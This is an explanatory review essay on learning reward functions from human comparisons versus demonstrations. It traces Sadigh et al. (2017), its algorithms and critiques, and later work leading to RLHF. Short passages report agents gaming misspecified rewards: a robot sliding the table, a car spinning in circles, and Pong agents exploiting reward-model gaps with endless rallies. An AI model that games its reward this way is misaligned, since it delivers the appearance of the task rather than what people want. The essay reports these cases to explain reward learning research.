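# Learning what people want from comparisons or from demonstrations: Sadigh et al. (2017) and the debate that followed

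## Why ask people to compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them?

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants by showing her two behaviours at a time and asking which she prefers. A competing method is learning from demonstrations, in which the person does the task herself and the robot infers her goal from what she does. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) favoured comparisons, arguing that people often find it hard to demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. They also supplied an algorithm that generates its own questions. Companies that train language models now collect similar human judgements, so the argument matters beyond the cars and robot arms that prompted it.

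Suppose a self-driving car has to change lanes while another car approaches from behind in the target lane. It can speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, uses this case to show how passengers differ. One who puts safety far above efficiency will want the car to merge behind, and one who likes speed will want it to merge in front. The car could learn what a passenger prefers by watching her drive. It could also show her both manoeuvres and ask which she prefers, as Sadigh and colleagues proposed.

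### What the robot has to learn

A robot that plans its own movements needs a rule for ranking them. Engineers call this rule a reward function, and it gives each possible behaviour a number, higher for better. They can write one by hand, but the results are sometimes absurd. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples from simulation. A robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table learned to slide the table instead, and a car rewarded for speed learned to spin in circles.

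The things to rank are trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions over a fixed time: where the car is at each moment, how fast it is going, what the steering and pedals do. The designer picks a few measurable properties of it, the features. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the dissertation that contains her own version of the paper, uses five for driving: distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. Adding each feature up over the whole trajectory ξ gives a short list of numbers, Φ(ξ), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

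R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The designer fixes the features in advance, so learning what the person wants means learning the weights w she gives them. Doubling every weight doubles every reward and leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. Because only the proportions of the weights affect the ranking, Sadigh et al. restrict w to vectors of length at most one.

For example, suppose merging in front scores 0.9 for speed and 0.8 for closeness to the other car, while merging behind scores 0.5 and 0.2. A passenger with a weight of 0.8 on speed and −0.4 on closeness gets a reward of 0.40 from merging in front and 0.32 from merging behind, so she prefers merging in front. A passenger with weights of 0.4 and −0.8 prefers merging behind, because her rewards are −0.28 in front and 0.04 behind.

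Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, recovers the weights from demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it a good choice. Since nobody drives perfectly, researchers usually suppose that the demonstrator aims for the best trajectory and misses somewhat:

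P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ(ξ))

The probability that a person with weights w produces trajectory ξ grows exponentially with the reward that ξ earns her. The number β sets how reliably she chooses high-reward trajectories. When β is zero she picks at random, and when β is large she nearly always picks the best one. The passenger who slightly favours merging in front (a reward of 0.40 against 0.32) is about 2.2 times as likely to demonstrate it as the alternative when β is 10, and about 55 times as likely when β is 50. The learner uses this formula to look for the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable.

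This allows for clumsiness, but only if the person's errors scatter around what they want. If the errors all lean the same way, the learner cannot distinguish them from a preference, and more demonstrations only increase its confidence in the wrong weights.

### Where demonstrations go wrong

People may be unable to demonstrate the behaviour they want. Sadigh and colleagues raise this objection first in their abstract, giving as examples the motion of a robot arm with many joints and an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Sadigh notes in her dissertation that people cannot coordinate seven joints at a time. Palan and colleagues add that the remote controls for robots are noisy, and that many offer fewer independent directions of movement than the robot has. A low β can account for random errors in the resulting demonstrations, but no value of β corrects the systematic errors caused by the controls.

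Skill at demonstrating does not help if a person does not want her own behaviour copied. A driver may handle the car exactly as she intends but prefer a calmer ride as a passenger. Sadigh and colleagues do not make this argument in the paper's abstract, but Sadigh makes it in her dissertation. She writes that people can show a car how they drive but not how they want it to drive, and cites a simulator study that Dragan co-wrote.

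What a demonstration reveals also depends on where it takes place. A driver alone on an empty motorway doesn't show how close she likes to get to other cars, because every trajectory open to her scores the same on that feature and its weight drops out of the calculation. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, imagine an owner who shows her car how to merge in front of a few ordinary drivers. The car later meets an aggressive driver, follows her examples as closely as it can, and crashes.

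Sadigh and colleagues mention this dependence on the training environment in their abstract, but they use it to argue for letting the learner choose its own questions. That seems the right use of it, since comparisons between dull trajectories on an empty road would be just as uninformative as demonstrations there. It affects demonstrations less directly, in a way Sadigh explains in the dissertation. The scenes that would settle an ambiguity are often rare, such as a forced choice between two bad outcomes, and an algorithm can produce them only in simulation. The person would then have to demonstrate by remote control, which would again make the behaviour hard to execute.

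In their abstract, Sadigh and colleagues reject numerical scores as well as demonstrations. They reject scores because people find it difficult to say how much reward an action or a trajectory should get. Instead of asking people to rate the safety of a manoeuvre from 1 to 10, Sadigh suggests asking whether one manoeuvre is more or less safe than another. Comparisons don't need a scale, so it doesn't matter if two people, or the same person at different times, would use the numbers differently. Sadigh objects to using scores as precise training data, but she did use ratings on a seven-point scale to check whether people liked the behaviour her method had learned.

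### How people drive and how they want to be driven

The main evidence that people reject copies of their own driving is a simulator study by Basu, Yang and colleagues, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018). They had presented the work at a conference in 2017, so Sadigh could cite it that summer. They recruited 15 students, 12 aged 18 to 24 and three aged 30 or 31, and sat each one at a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. After some practice, the students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route for 15 to 20 minutes, with instructions to drive as they would on real roads.

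The students returned on a later date as passengers in a simulated autonomous car. It drove four tasks from the route, each in four styles: deliberately aggressive, deliberately defensive, another student's, and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was their own. They also changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot had recognised their own driving by the quirks of the simulator's controls. For each task, the students rated every style on seven-point scales, including how much they would want it for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. Separately, the researchers scored how defensive each drive was by averaging quantities such as the gap to the car in front, the braking distance and the speed in turns.

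On average, the students gave their top ratings to driving more defensive than their own (p = 0.012), without realising it. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, and the defensiveness of the two styles correlated at 0.86. Yet 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their real style, and the defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. During a replay of their own driving, one student remarked that the car was leaving more room than they probably would have.

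IRL's noisy-demonstrator model cannot handle this, because the students' preferences differed systematically from their driving. A system that learned from the first session could have reproduced that driving faithfully and still given them a car they would mark down. Making the car more cautious by a fixed amount would not have solved the problem either. Basu and colleagues found a significant difference on only two of the four tasks: a lane change with another car coming up fast, and a left turn at traffic lights. On a simpler lane change, the average preference was less defensive than the students' own driving.

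The finding about self-knowledge counts against a different shortcut, which is to skip the rides and ask people whether the car should drive like them. Most of the students would presumably have said yes, with a mistaken idea of how they drive. Showing people behaviour and recording their reactions avoids this problem, because they can dislike a ride without knowing their own habits. The 0.86 correlation can also be read less charitably, though. The students gave both ratings in the same interview, and someone who has just enjoyed a ride may be inclined to think that she drives that way. The correlation would then owe as much to vanity as to honest error, and the study's design cannot separate the two.

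The study had only 15 participants, all students, so its measurements do not generalise very far. The test behind the headline result has 60 degrees of freedom, which treats four tasks by the same person as if they came from four people, so the p-value is probably too small. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the other six never did. The students also had only a few driving styles to choose from. On the simpler lane change, several already drove more defensively than the "defensive" car, so those who picked it were choosing a bolder style than their own. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they learned only which of a few options people liked best. The simulator did not move, which may have dulled the sense of speed. Still, I think examples from even a few people are enough to show that a designer cannot assume a person's driving shows how she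 wants to be driven.

Even that point may not hold for everyone. *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) describes a study of 352 people by engineers at Florida Atlantic University. People who trusted self-driving cars stood out by wanting one about as aggressive as they thought their own driving was. But the study relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, and the students in the simulator were poor judges of theirs.

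The simulator study also tested copying against ratings rather than pairwise questions. It gives designers a reason to distrust demonstrations, but only indirect support for using comparisons instead.

### What a demonstration has in its favour

A comparison has two possible answers, so it can yield at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues point out. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A comparison usually yields less. If the learner was already 90 per cent sure of the answer, hearing it gives at most about 0.47 bits on average. If the person cannot tell the two trajectories apart and guesses, the answer gives no information.

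Each comparison gives the learner one bit, which at best halves the set of candidates. Suppose a learner wants to place each of five weights at one of ten levels. That makes 100,000 combinations, and identifying the right one takes at least 17 comparisons, even if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly and the person never makes a mistake. Finer levels and mistaken answers raise the number. Basu warns that it can reach the thousands when a deep neural network replaces the weighted sum.

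A demonstration can carry more than one bit of information because the person chooses among far more than two trajectories. When she steers into a gap, she rejects every other path and speed she could have taken, and under the noisy-demonstrator model, all of those alternatives are evidence about her weights. If she could choose among 1,024 clearly different trajectories, a single choice could carry up to ten bits.

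Sadigh grants the point in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want*, where she calls demonstrations informative but noisy, and preferences far more accurate, though each gives at most one bit of information. Palan and colleagues, including Sadigh, argue that preferences are more accurate because choosing between two trajectories is easier than producing one, and because people are reacting to the robot's behaviour instead of their own. Both reasons are plausible, and the simulator study gives some evidence that people's judgements of a ride don't match the way they drive.

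If demonstrations are rich and comparisons precise, it makes sense to use both. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations first, then choosing questions by their expected information, as it does in the reverse order. This is because the robot can choose better questions once it has a rough idea of the weights, whereas a demonstration adds the same information whenever it arrives. But the proof assumes that the noisy-demonstrator model is correct. If a driver demonstrates a style she would dislike as a passenger, she gives the robot a lot of evidence for the wrong reward function. The comparisons that follow have to correct this, and each provides at most one bit of information.

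## How does the method choose its questions and learn from the answers?

Each answer yields at most one bit, so Sadigh and colleagues avoid wasting questions by keeping a running estimate of the person's weights and using it to design each new question. In her dissertation, Sadigh describes the procedure as a loop: sample from the current estimate, build a pair of trajectories, ask which one the person prefers, update the estimate, and repeat.

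### From an answer to a new estimate

The estimate is a probability distribution over weight vectors w. At the start, every vector of length at most one is equally likely. A question shows the person trajectories A and B, and the learner needs only the difference between their features, ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B). If w·ψ is positive, a person with weights w gets more reward from A. Let I be +1 if she picks A and −1 if she picks B. The method assumes that she answers with probability

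P(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·ψ))

Under this logistic answer model, a person who values the two trajectories equally picks each with probability 0.5, and the wider the gap in reward, the more reliably she picks the better one. The noisy-demonstrator formula reduces to this model when there are only two trajectories to choose from and β is one. The algorithm assumes that people make errors that follow this model, and it cannot check whether they do.

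For the two passengers in the lane-change example, merging in front differs from merging behind by ψ = (0.4, 0.6). The one who likes speed gets 0.08 more reward from merging in front, but the model gives her only a 52 per cent chance of choosing it. The cautious one has a 42 per cent chance. The learner gains very little from answers this noisy, so the designer has to scale the features to make rewards differ by more than a few tenths. A shorter w also represents a less reliable person, because it brings the predicted probabilities closer to 50 per cent.

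The method uses Bayes' rule to update each candidate's probability, multiplying it by the probability of the person's answer under that candidate and then rescaling. Suppose there are only two candidates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both equally likely, and the question has ψ = (2, −2). The probability of answer A is 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.12 under the second. If the person picks A, the first candidate's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88 and the second's falls to 0.12. Later answers can still correct a mistake because the second candidate's probability remains above zero.

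With five features there are too many candidates to list, so Sadigh samples them with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which is a random walk through the space of weights. The walk always accepts a step to a more probable point and sometimes accepts one to a less probable point, so in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its probability. It works well here because the distribution is log-concave, so there are no separate peaks where the walk could get stuck.

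It helps to start the walk at the top of the distribution, but under the logistic model finding the top takes an extra optimisation. Sadigh avoids this by replacing the logistic function with a similar one:

f(w) = min(1, exp(I w·ψ))

Candidates consistent with the answer keep their full weight, and the others lose more weight the more strongly they conflict with it. The zero vector always keeps its full weight, so the walk can start there. The replacement leaves the probabilities in the two-candidate example unchanged. The second candidate's weight shrinks to 0.135 of its previous value, and rescaling again gives 0.88 and 0.12. But the replacement can greatly affect which question the learner asks.

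### Building a question

"Volume" in volume removal means the total weight on all the candidates before rescaling. Each answer lowers it. The learner does not know which answer is coming, so it scores a question by the smaller of the two possible reductions and looks for the question with the highest score:

max over ψ of min{ E[1 − P(+1 | w)], E[1 − P(−1 | w)] }

E is the average over the current estimate. A question scores badly if the learner can already predict the answer, because the expected answer would remove little weight. Each question cuts the ball of candidates with a plane through its centre, and a good question leaves about half of the weight on either side.

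Each ψ has to come from two trajectories that the car could drive, so the learner adjusts the starting positions, the other car's actions, and two sequences of controls for the person's own car. Averaging over the sampled weight vectors gives the score a gradient with respect to all of these, which a standard optimiser can use to increase the score. The two trajectories always share a starting state and the same behaviour by the other car, so the person compares only the driving of their own car.

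### How well it worked in 2017

Sadigh et al. first tested the algorithm in a driving simulation with an ideal user, a program that answered every question using the true weights. They measured success by the average cosine of the angle between the candidate weights and the true weights, which is 0 at the start and 1 when they line up. They compared the algorithm with two other methods. The first drew a random scene and two weight vectors from the current estimate, then showed the best trajectory for each vector. The second searched only a set of questions sampled beforehand for the one that removed the most volume. Their algorithm got closer to the true weights than the first (t(1999) = 122.4) and the second (t(1999) = 35.4), with p below 0.0001 for both.

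These t-values show that the advantage was consistent but reveal little about its size. They imply 2,000 paired measurements, possibly from ten runs of 200 questions each. If so, the measurements within a run are not independent and the statistics are inflated. Sadigh et al. also report a variant in which the algorithms could choose ψ directly, without having to find drivable trajectories. Active choice still helped in that variant, but building questions from scratch was no better than searching a fixed set. The case for building them from scratch therefore depends on how hard it is to cover the space of trajectories by sampling.

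Sadigh then ran a usability study in which people answered ten questions each. Everyone's estimate started from the same reference distribution instead of the uniform one. Each person then rated driving produced by the learned weights, by slightly altered weights and by heavily altered weights. People preferred the driving from the learned weights, but most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method can personalise a car. She attributes this to the features and the simulator. The shared starting point may also have contributed, because ten answers provide little information for adjusting five weights.

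In a follow-up, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) asked ten people 150 questions each about a driving task and another 150 about a task where a robot tosses a ball towards two baskets. The driving weights were still similar for all but two people. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other treated some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The tossing task divided the same ten people into four groups, mostly by which basket they favoured. So the method can detect differences between people where they exist. With four features in the driving task, people may not have had much to disagree about. The method also needed about 70 questions to learn safe and sensible driving, which suggests that the 2017 study's results from ten questions depended a good deal on the head start.

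### Making the questions faster

Bıyık and Sadigh found that the original method took 79.2 seconds to generate one driving question, so someone answering 150 questions would wait more than three hours. They cut this to about 5.5 seconds per question by generating questions in batches of ten. Their program starts from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and keeps the 200 with the highest scores. To avoid ten near-copies of the same question, it then finds the two most similar questions, discards the lower-scoring one, and repeats until ten are left.

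The drawback is that the learner chooses all ten questions before it gets any answers. In a simple linear system, asking one question at a time did teach the learner more per question. But it did worse than batches in the tossing task and in a lunar-landing game, and Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its search over continuous trajectories settled on poor questions. They also acknowledge that the timing comparison is uneven, because the batch version selects from ready-made pairs while the original builds its own. Part of the speed-up therefore comes from giving up this synthesis, which the 2017 paper presented as a main contribution. A later version of the work, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), fills each batch using a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar items. This method outperformed both one-at-a-time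 and random questioning.

### What the guarantee covers

The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it looks for the best next question and ignores the ones after it. Sadigh et al. prove that it still removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For ε = 0.05 the factor is about three, so 60 greedy questions remove at least 95 per cent as much volume as the best strategy's 20. The proof relies on diminishing returns, since a question removes no more volume late in the process than it would have early on. For batches of b questions, Bıyık and Sadigh prove a weaker bound, with a factor of b·ln(1/ε), by pessimistically assuming that only one question per batch is useful.

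Sadigh assumes that the learner updates with the logistic function, that people answer exactly as it predicts, and that neither the sampling nor the search for trajectories introduces errors. The last is a strong assumption, because the search can stop at a question that is better only than similar questions, and she says that one cannot make strict claims about the algorithm's convergence in practice. There may also be no drivable pair of trajectories that separates the remaining candidates, and then even the best strategy does badly.

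The more serious limitation is that the theorem bounds the volume removed, whereas the abstract of the 2017 paper claims a bound on the number of iterations needed to converge. A learner can remove volume without getting any closer to the true weights. Suppose it shows the person the same trajectory twice. Then ψ is zero, each answer has a probability of 0.5 under every candidate, and either answer halves every candidate's weight. Ten such questions remove 99.9 per cent of the volume, but after rescaling, the estimate is the same as it was at the start.

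### The identical-trajectory problem

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that no question scores higher on volume removal than this useless question. With K trajectories to choose from, volume removal minimizes the sum of the squared answer probabilities. The probabilities add up to one, so this sum cannot fall below 1/K. Identical trajectories reach that minimum because every answer is equally likely.

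In the two-candidate example with ψ = (2, −2), one candidate predicts A with probability 0.88 and the other with 0.12, so the average is 0.5. The question scores 0.5 on volume removal, but so does a pair of identical trajectories. The score reflects only that the learner cannot predict the answer, whether because it is unsure what the person wants or because the person has nothing to choose between.

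Expected information gain does make this distinction. It is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The first term is one bit for both questions. When the trajectories are identical, knowing the weights would not help to predict the answer, so the second term is also one bit and the gain is zero. For ψ = (2, −2), the second term is about 0.53 bits, so the gain is about 0.47 bits.

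| Score | ψ = (2, −2) | Identical trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removal, logistic function | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Volume removal, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)) | 0.43 | 0 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.47 | 0 |

The middle row complicates the criticism of the 2017 method. Under the replacement function, identical trajectories leave every candidate at full weight and remove nothing, which makes them the worst possible question. The criticism therefore depends on which function the 2017 objective used, and the dissertation supports both readings. Sadigh defines f as the logistic function and writes the objective in terms of f, but in practice she substitutes the min form, which she says makes sampling faster. Her pseudocode updates the estimate with the min form, while her theorem assumes the logistic one. If the program used the min form throughout, it did not have the flaw, but the guarantee did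 not apply to it, because the proof needs the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one and under the min form they add up to more.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked well in earlier studies because the optimiser usually misses the global optimum and stops at local optima, which are more informative than the global one. That may be right for programs that score questions with the logistic function, as theirs did, but the min form would be a simpler explanation for the 2017 results.

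### Asking easier questions

A question can be useless even when its two options differ. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have it ask the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1, which splits the range in half, but the person cannot tell the two speeds apart. Information gain penalises such a pair and takes no longer to compute. Choosing questions greedily by information gain also has a guarantee of the same form, stated in terms of information about the weights instead of volume, although the proof still assumes that the answer model is correct.

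Fifteen people tried both methods in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 tried them on a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and an arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people could not tell apart. At the end of the simulations, participants compared the behaviour each method had learned for them and preferred the result of information gain (p < 0.05). Before starting, everyone had ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. People without that preparation might answer less consistently, and information gain's advantage could be larger or smaller for them.

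Bıyık and colleagues also tried an "About Equal" button in simulation. With the button, identical trajectories are no longer an optimum of volume removal. It reduced wrong answers under both methods, but the robot still learned faster with information gain. The researchers also added a stopping rule. The designer gives each question a penalty, for instance based on the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops once no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Waiting for a better question later would not help, because information gain also has diminishing returns.

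### When good questions look like bad behaviour

When a robot chooses questions by information gain, the person can see no improvement in the options even as the robot learns what she wants. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the geometry of information gain. The robot is most uncertain about her answer when its current estimate gives all the options the same reward. To make the choice easy for her, the method also favours options that are as far apart as possible. If the possible features fill a ball, the widest set of options with equal estimated rewards is the slice through the centre, where the estimated reward is zero. As the estimate approaches the truth, the true reward of those options also approaches zero. For example, a robot that is almost certain the weights are (1, 0) would compare features of (0, 1) with (0, −1), both worth nothing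 to her, when it could have shown her (1, 0).

Dennler and colleagues' algorithm, CMA-ES-IG, combines information gain with an existing search method, CMA-ES. In CMA-ES, the user ranks a few behaviours sampled from a probability distribution, and the distribution then shifts towards the ones she ranked highly. On its own, CMA-ES tends to offer behaviours that look alike, so CMA-ES-IG sorts a large sample into clusters and shows her the centre of each one. Users taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures, and they preferred CMA-ES-IG to the alternatives. Poor behaviour during training matters little if the user is a designer who only wants accurate weights, but more if she is a customer who may give up after a dozen questions.

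*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limit, the scene in which the trajectories take place. It changes the terrain a delivery robot has to cross, or the positions of objects on a table, and looks for the environment that allows the most informative question. Within each environment, it samples varied weight vectors from the current estimate, plans the best trajectory for each vector, and picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain.

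Tung and colleagues write that existing methods typically stay in a single environment. The 2017 algorithm was a partial exception because it chose the starting positions and the other car's actions, but Bıyık and Sadigh later fixed the other car's actions to make the trajectories more realistic. CRED produces trajectories much like the non-active method that the 2017 algorithm outperformed, which showed the best trajectory for each of two sampled weight vectors. But CRED generates many such trajectories and chooses which pairs to show. It learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than the methods Tung and colleagues compared it with, and users reported a lower mental workload. CRED uses the same logistic answer model, limit on the length of w and Metropolis sampling as the 2017 algorithm.

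## Did comparisons replace demonstrations, in robots and in language models?

Comparisons did not replace demonstrations in either field. Roboticists soon combined the two, and the companies that train language models came to do so too, usually starting with demonstrations. There is good evidence that adding comparisons helps, but much less evidence on how well comparisons would work alone.

### One demonstration, then questions

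Palan and colleagues built a system called DemPref that learns first from a demonstration and then from comparisons. It applies the noisy-demonstrator formula to the demonstration to get a rough distribution over the weights, then narrows that distribution with volume-removal questions, as in the 2017 method. In a simulated driving task, one demonstration and 10 questions brought the estimate as close to the true weights as 30 questions did without a demonstration. Matching that combination without a demonstration took 35 questions in a lunar-landing game and 20 in a task where a robot arm reaches for a goal. A single demonstration thus replaced between 10 and 25 questions, depending on the task.

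More demonstrations did not always help. In the reaching task, three gave a worse estimate than one, though better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce in this task. Three poor demonstrations introduce more error than one, so the answers to the comparisons have more to correct. These demonstrations came from a planning program that knew the true weights. People steering a real arm from a keyboard would probably give worse ones.

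In a variant called iterated correction, the person ranks her demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task with a poor demonstration, the learner would have needed far more than 25 ordinary questions to learn as much as it did from ten of these.

Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach for a goal, avoid an obstacle and stay low. Each person trained it once with IRL, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions without iterated correction. The participants then watched the results in a layout different from the one used in training. They rated the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.0201 for both), but did not find it significantly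 easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait for each question, which was about 45 seconds, or more than 11 minutes over 15 questions.

The IRL robot often did not try to reach the goal. It had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the robot in one test layout than in training. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have solved this, so DemPref's advantage may be partly due to a weak IRL baseline.

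The study compares a combination of demonstrations and questions with IRL. It did not train the robot with questions alone, so it cannot show that comparisons beat demonstrations. The two systems also did not get equal human effort. Palan and colleagues chose five demonstrations and 15 questions because a simulated user reached similar accuracy with either system, but the simulation did not account for the difficulty a person may have with a keyboard. A fairer test of the 2017 argument would give each method the same amount of a person's time. Neither Palan and colleagues nor Bıyık and colleagues, who extended the work, ran such a test. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, writes that comparative feedback outperforms standard IRL, but this claim covers comparisons used alongside demonstrations as well as in place of them.

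To check their proof that demonstrations should come first, Bıyık and colleagues had simulated users give one demonstration either before or after up to 15 questions. Starting with the demonstration gave consistently better estimates, but the difference was small, and either order beat questions alone, especially early on. The demonstration was the trajectory with the highest true reward in the researchers' collection. They usually set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, to allow for worse ones, against an implicit 1 for comparisons, so a given difference in reward counts one-fiftieth as much in a demonstration. They leave open how many demonstrations a robot should collect.

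### Asking for a reason

Another way round the one-bit limit is to ask for more than a choice between A and B. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which trajectory they preferred and also which feature was most responsible for the preference. With seven driving features there are 14 possible answers, which raises the ceiling from one bit to about 3.8. The learner assumes that people tend to name the feature that makes the largest weighted difference between the two trajectories:

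P(f | w) ∝ exp(β w_f |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|)

Ten students answered 20 questions of each kind. They then compared the two resulting driving styles in ten new scenes and chose the one learned with reasons 74 per cent of the time. However, the richer questions took more effort because each required two answers.

Giving reasons also seemed to make people's comparisons more reliable. In a pilot study, the β that best fitted their choices was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with reasons. If one trajectory is better by 0.5, a person with the lower β picks it 69 per cent of the time, and a person with the higher β picks it 94 per cent of the time. Part of the gain may come from how the pairs were chosen, because the algorithm favoured trajectories that differed in only a few features. But participants did report that the extra question helped them compare.

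This method works only if the features mean something to the person answering, and the method that led to today's language models has no such features.

### Descent or shared ancestry?

In June 2017, a month before Sadigh and colleagues presented their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made nearly the same case for comparisons. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. One paper is unlikely to have inspired the other, because they appeared only a month apart and Christiano and colleagues do not cite the Sadigh paper. The closest link is Dragan, who co-wrote the Sadigh paper and an earlier paper on cooperative IRL that Christiano and colleagues do cite.

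In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published a method for learning robot policies from an expert's preferences, and in 2012 they added active selection. Christiano and colleagues write that they follow the same basic approach as the 2012 paper and a 2014 sequel, and that their way of asking questions closely follows Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012). The Akrour papers assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues used Bayesian inference and asked about pairs of trajectories, although a program supplied the answers.

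The Sadigh method is in some ways closer to these earlier methods than the Christiano method is. It uses hand-coded features, Bayesian inference and active questions, all of which were in the literature by 2012. Sadigh and colleagues claim novelty for their questions, which consist of continuous trajectories in scenes with other moving agents. They write that they build on label ranking, which learns to put a set of labels in order. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) had already used label ranking in reinforcement learning, in a paper that Christiano and colleagues cite. Both 2017 papers also use the logistic choice model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. This overlap suggests that the two methods have common origins, and Basu, Singhal and Dragan cited both papers in 2018.

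### Comparisons without hand-written features

Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward at each moment from what the agent observes and does. Training consists of three processes that run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and learns by reinforcement learning to get more of the predicted reward.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which she prefers, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them.
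3. The reward model learns to predict her choices.

The predictions use the Sadigh paper's logistic answer model, with w·Φ replaced by the network's reward summed over each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, which allows for lapses of attention. A person then picks a much worse clip at least 5 per cent of the time, whereas under the plain logistic model she would almost never pick it.

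On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 answers each. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human answers beat those trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agents trained on human answers never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that people can judge but not perform, using 900 answers that took less than an hour to give. They did not compare their method with learning from demonstrations.

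People have to keep giving answers as the agent learns. When the researchers collected all the answers at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents sometimes exploited what it missed. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

### Demonstrations return

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) returned to demonstrations in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained agents to imitate human players, then refined them with comparisons. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. Palan and colleagues describe this work as a precedent for DemPref, but say it learns a collective reward function and needs more data than people can easily supply by controlling physical robots.

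Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also used demonstrations first and then comparisons, this time for language, in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. Their model first learned to imitate summaries that people had written of Reddit posts. Human raters then compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned from their choices, and the summariser was trained to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that learned only from demonstrations. So comparisons can help a system outperform the people it first imitated, as the 2017 argument would predict. But the comparisons were added to the demonstrations and required much more labour, so this study didn't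 compare the two methods at equal effort either.

InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, made demonstrations followed by comparisons a standard recipe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, which were contractors' written answers to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 or so prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model to score well on it.

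The case for comparisons is a little different for language models. People don't have to control a robot to demonstrate an answer, and a contractor can write a polite refusal or a short summary well enough. But many tasks have no single correct answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one without being able to write a better poem or say what would make a poem correct.

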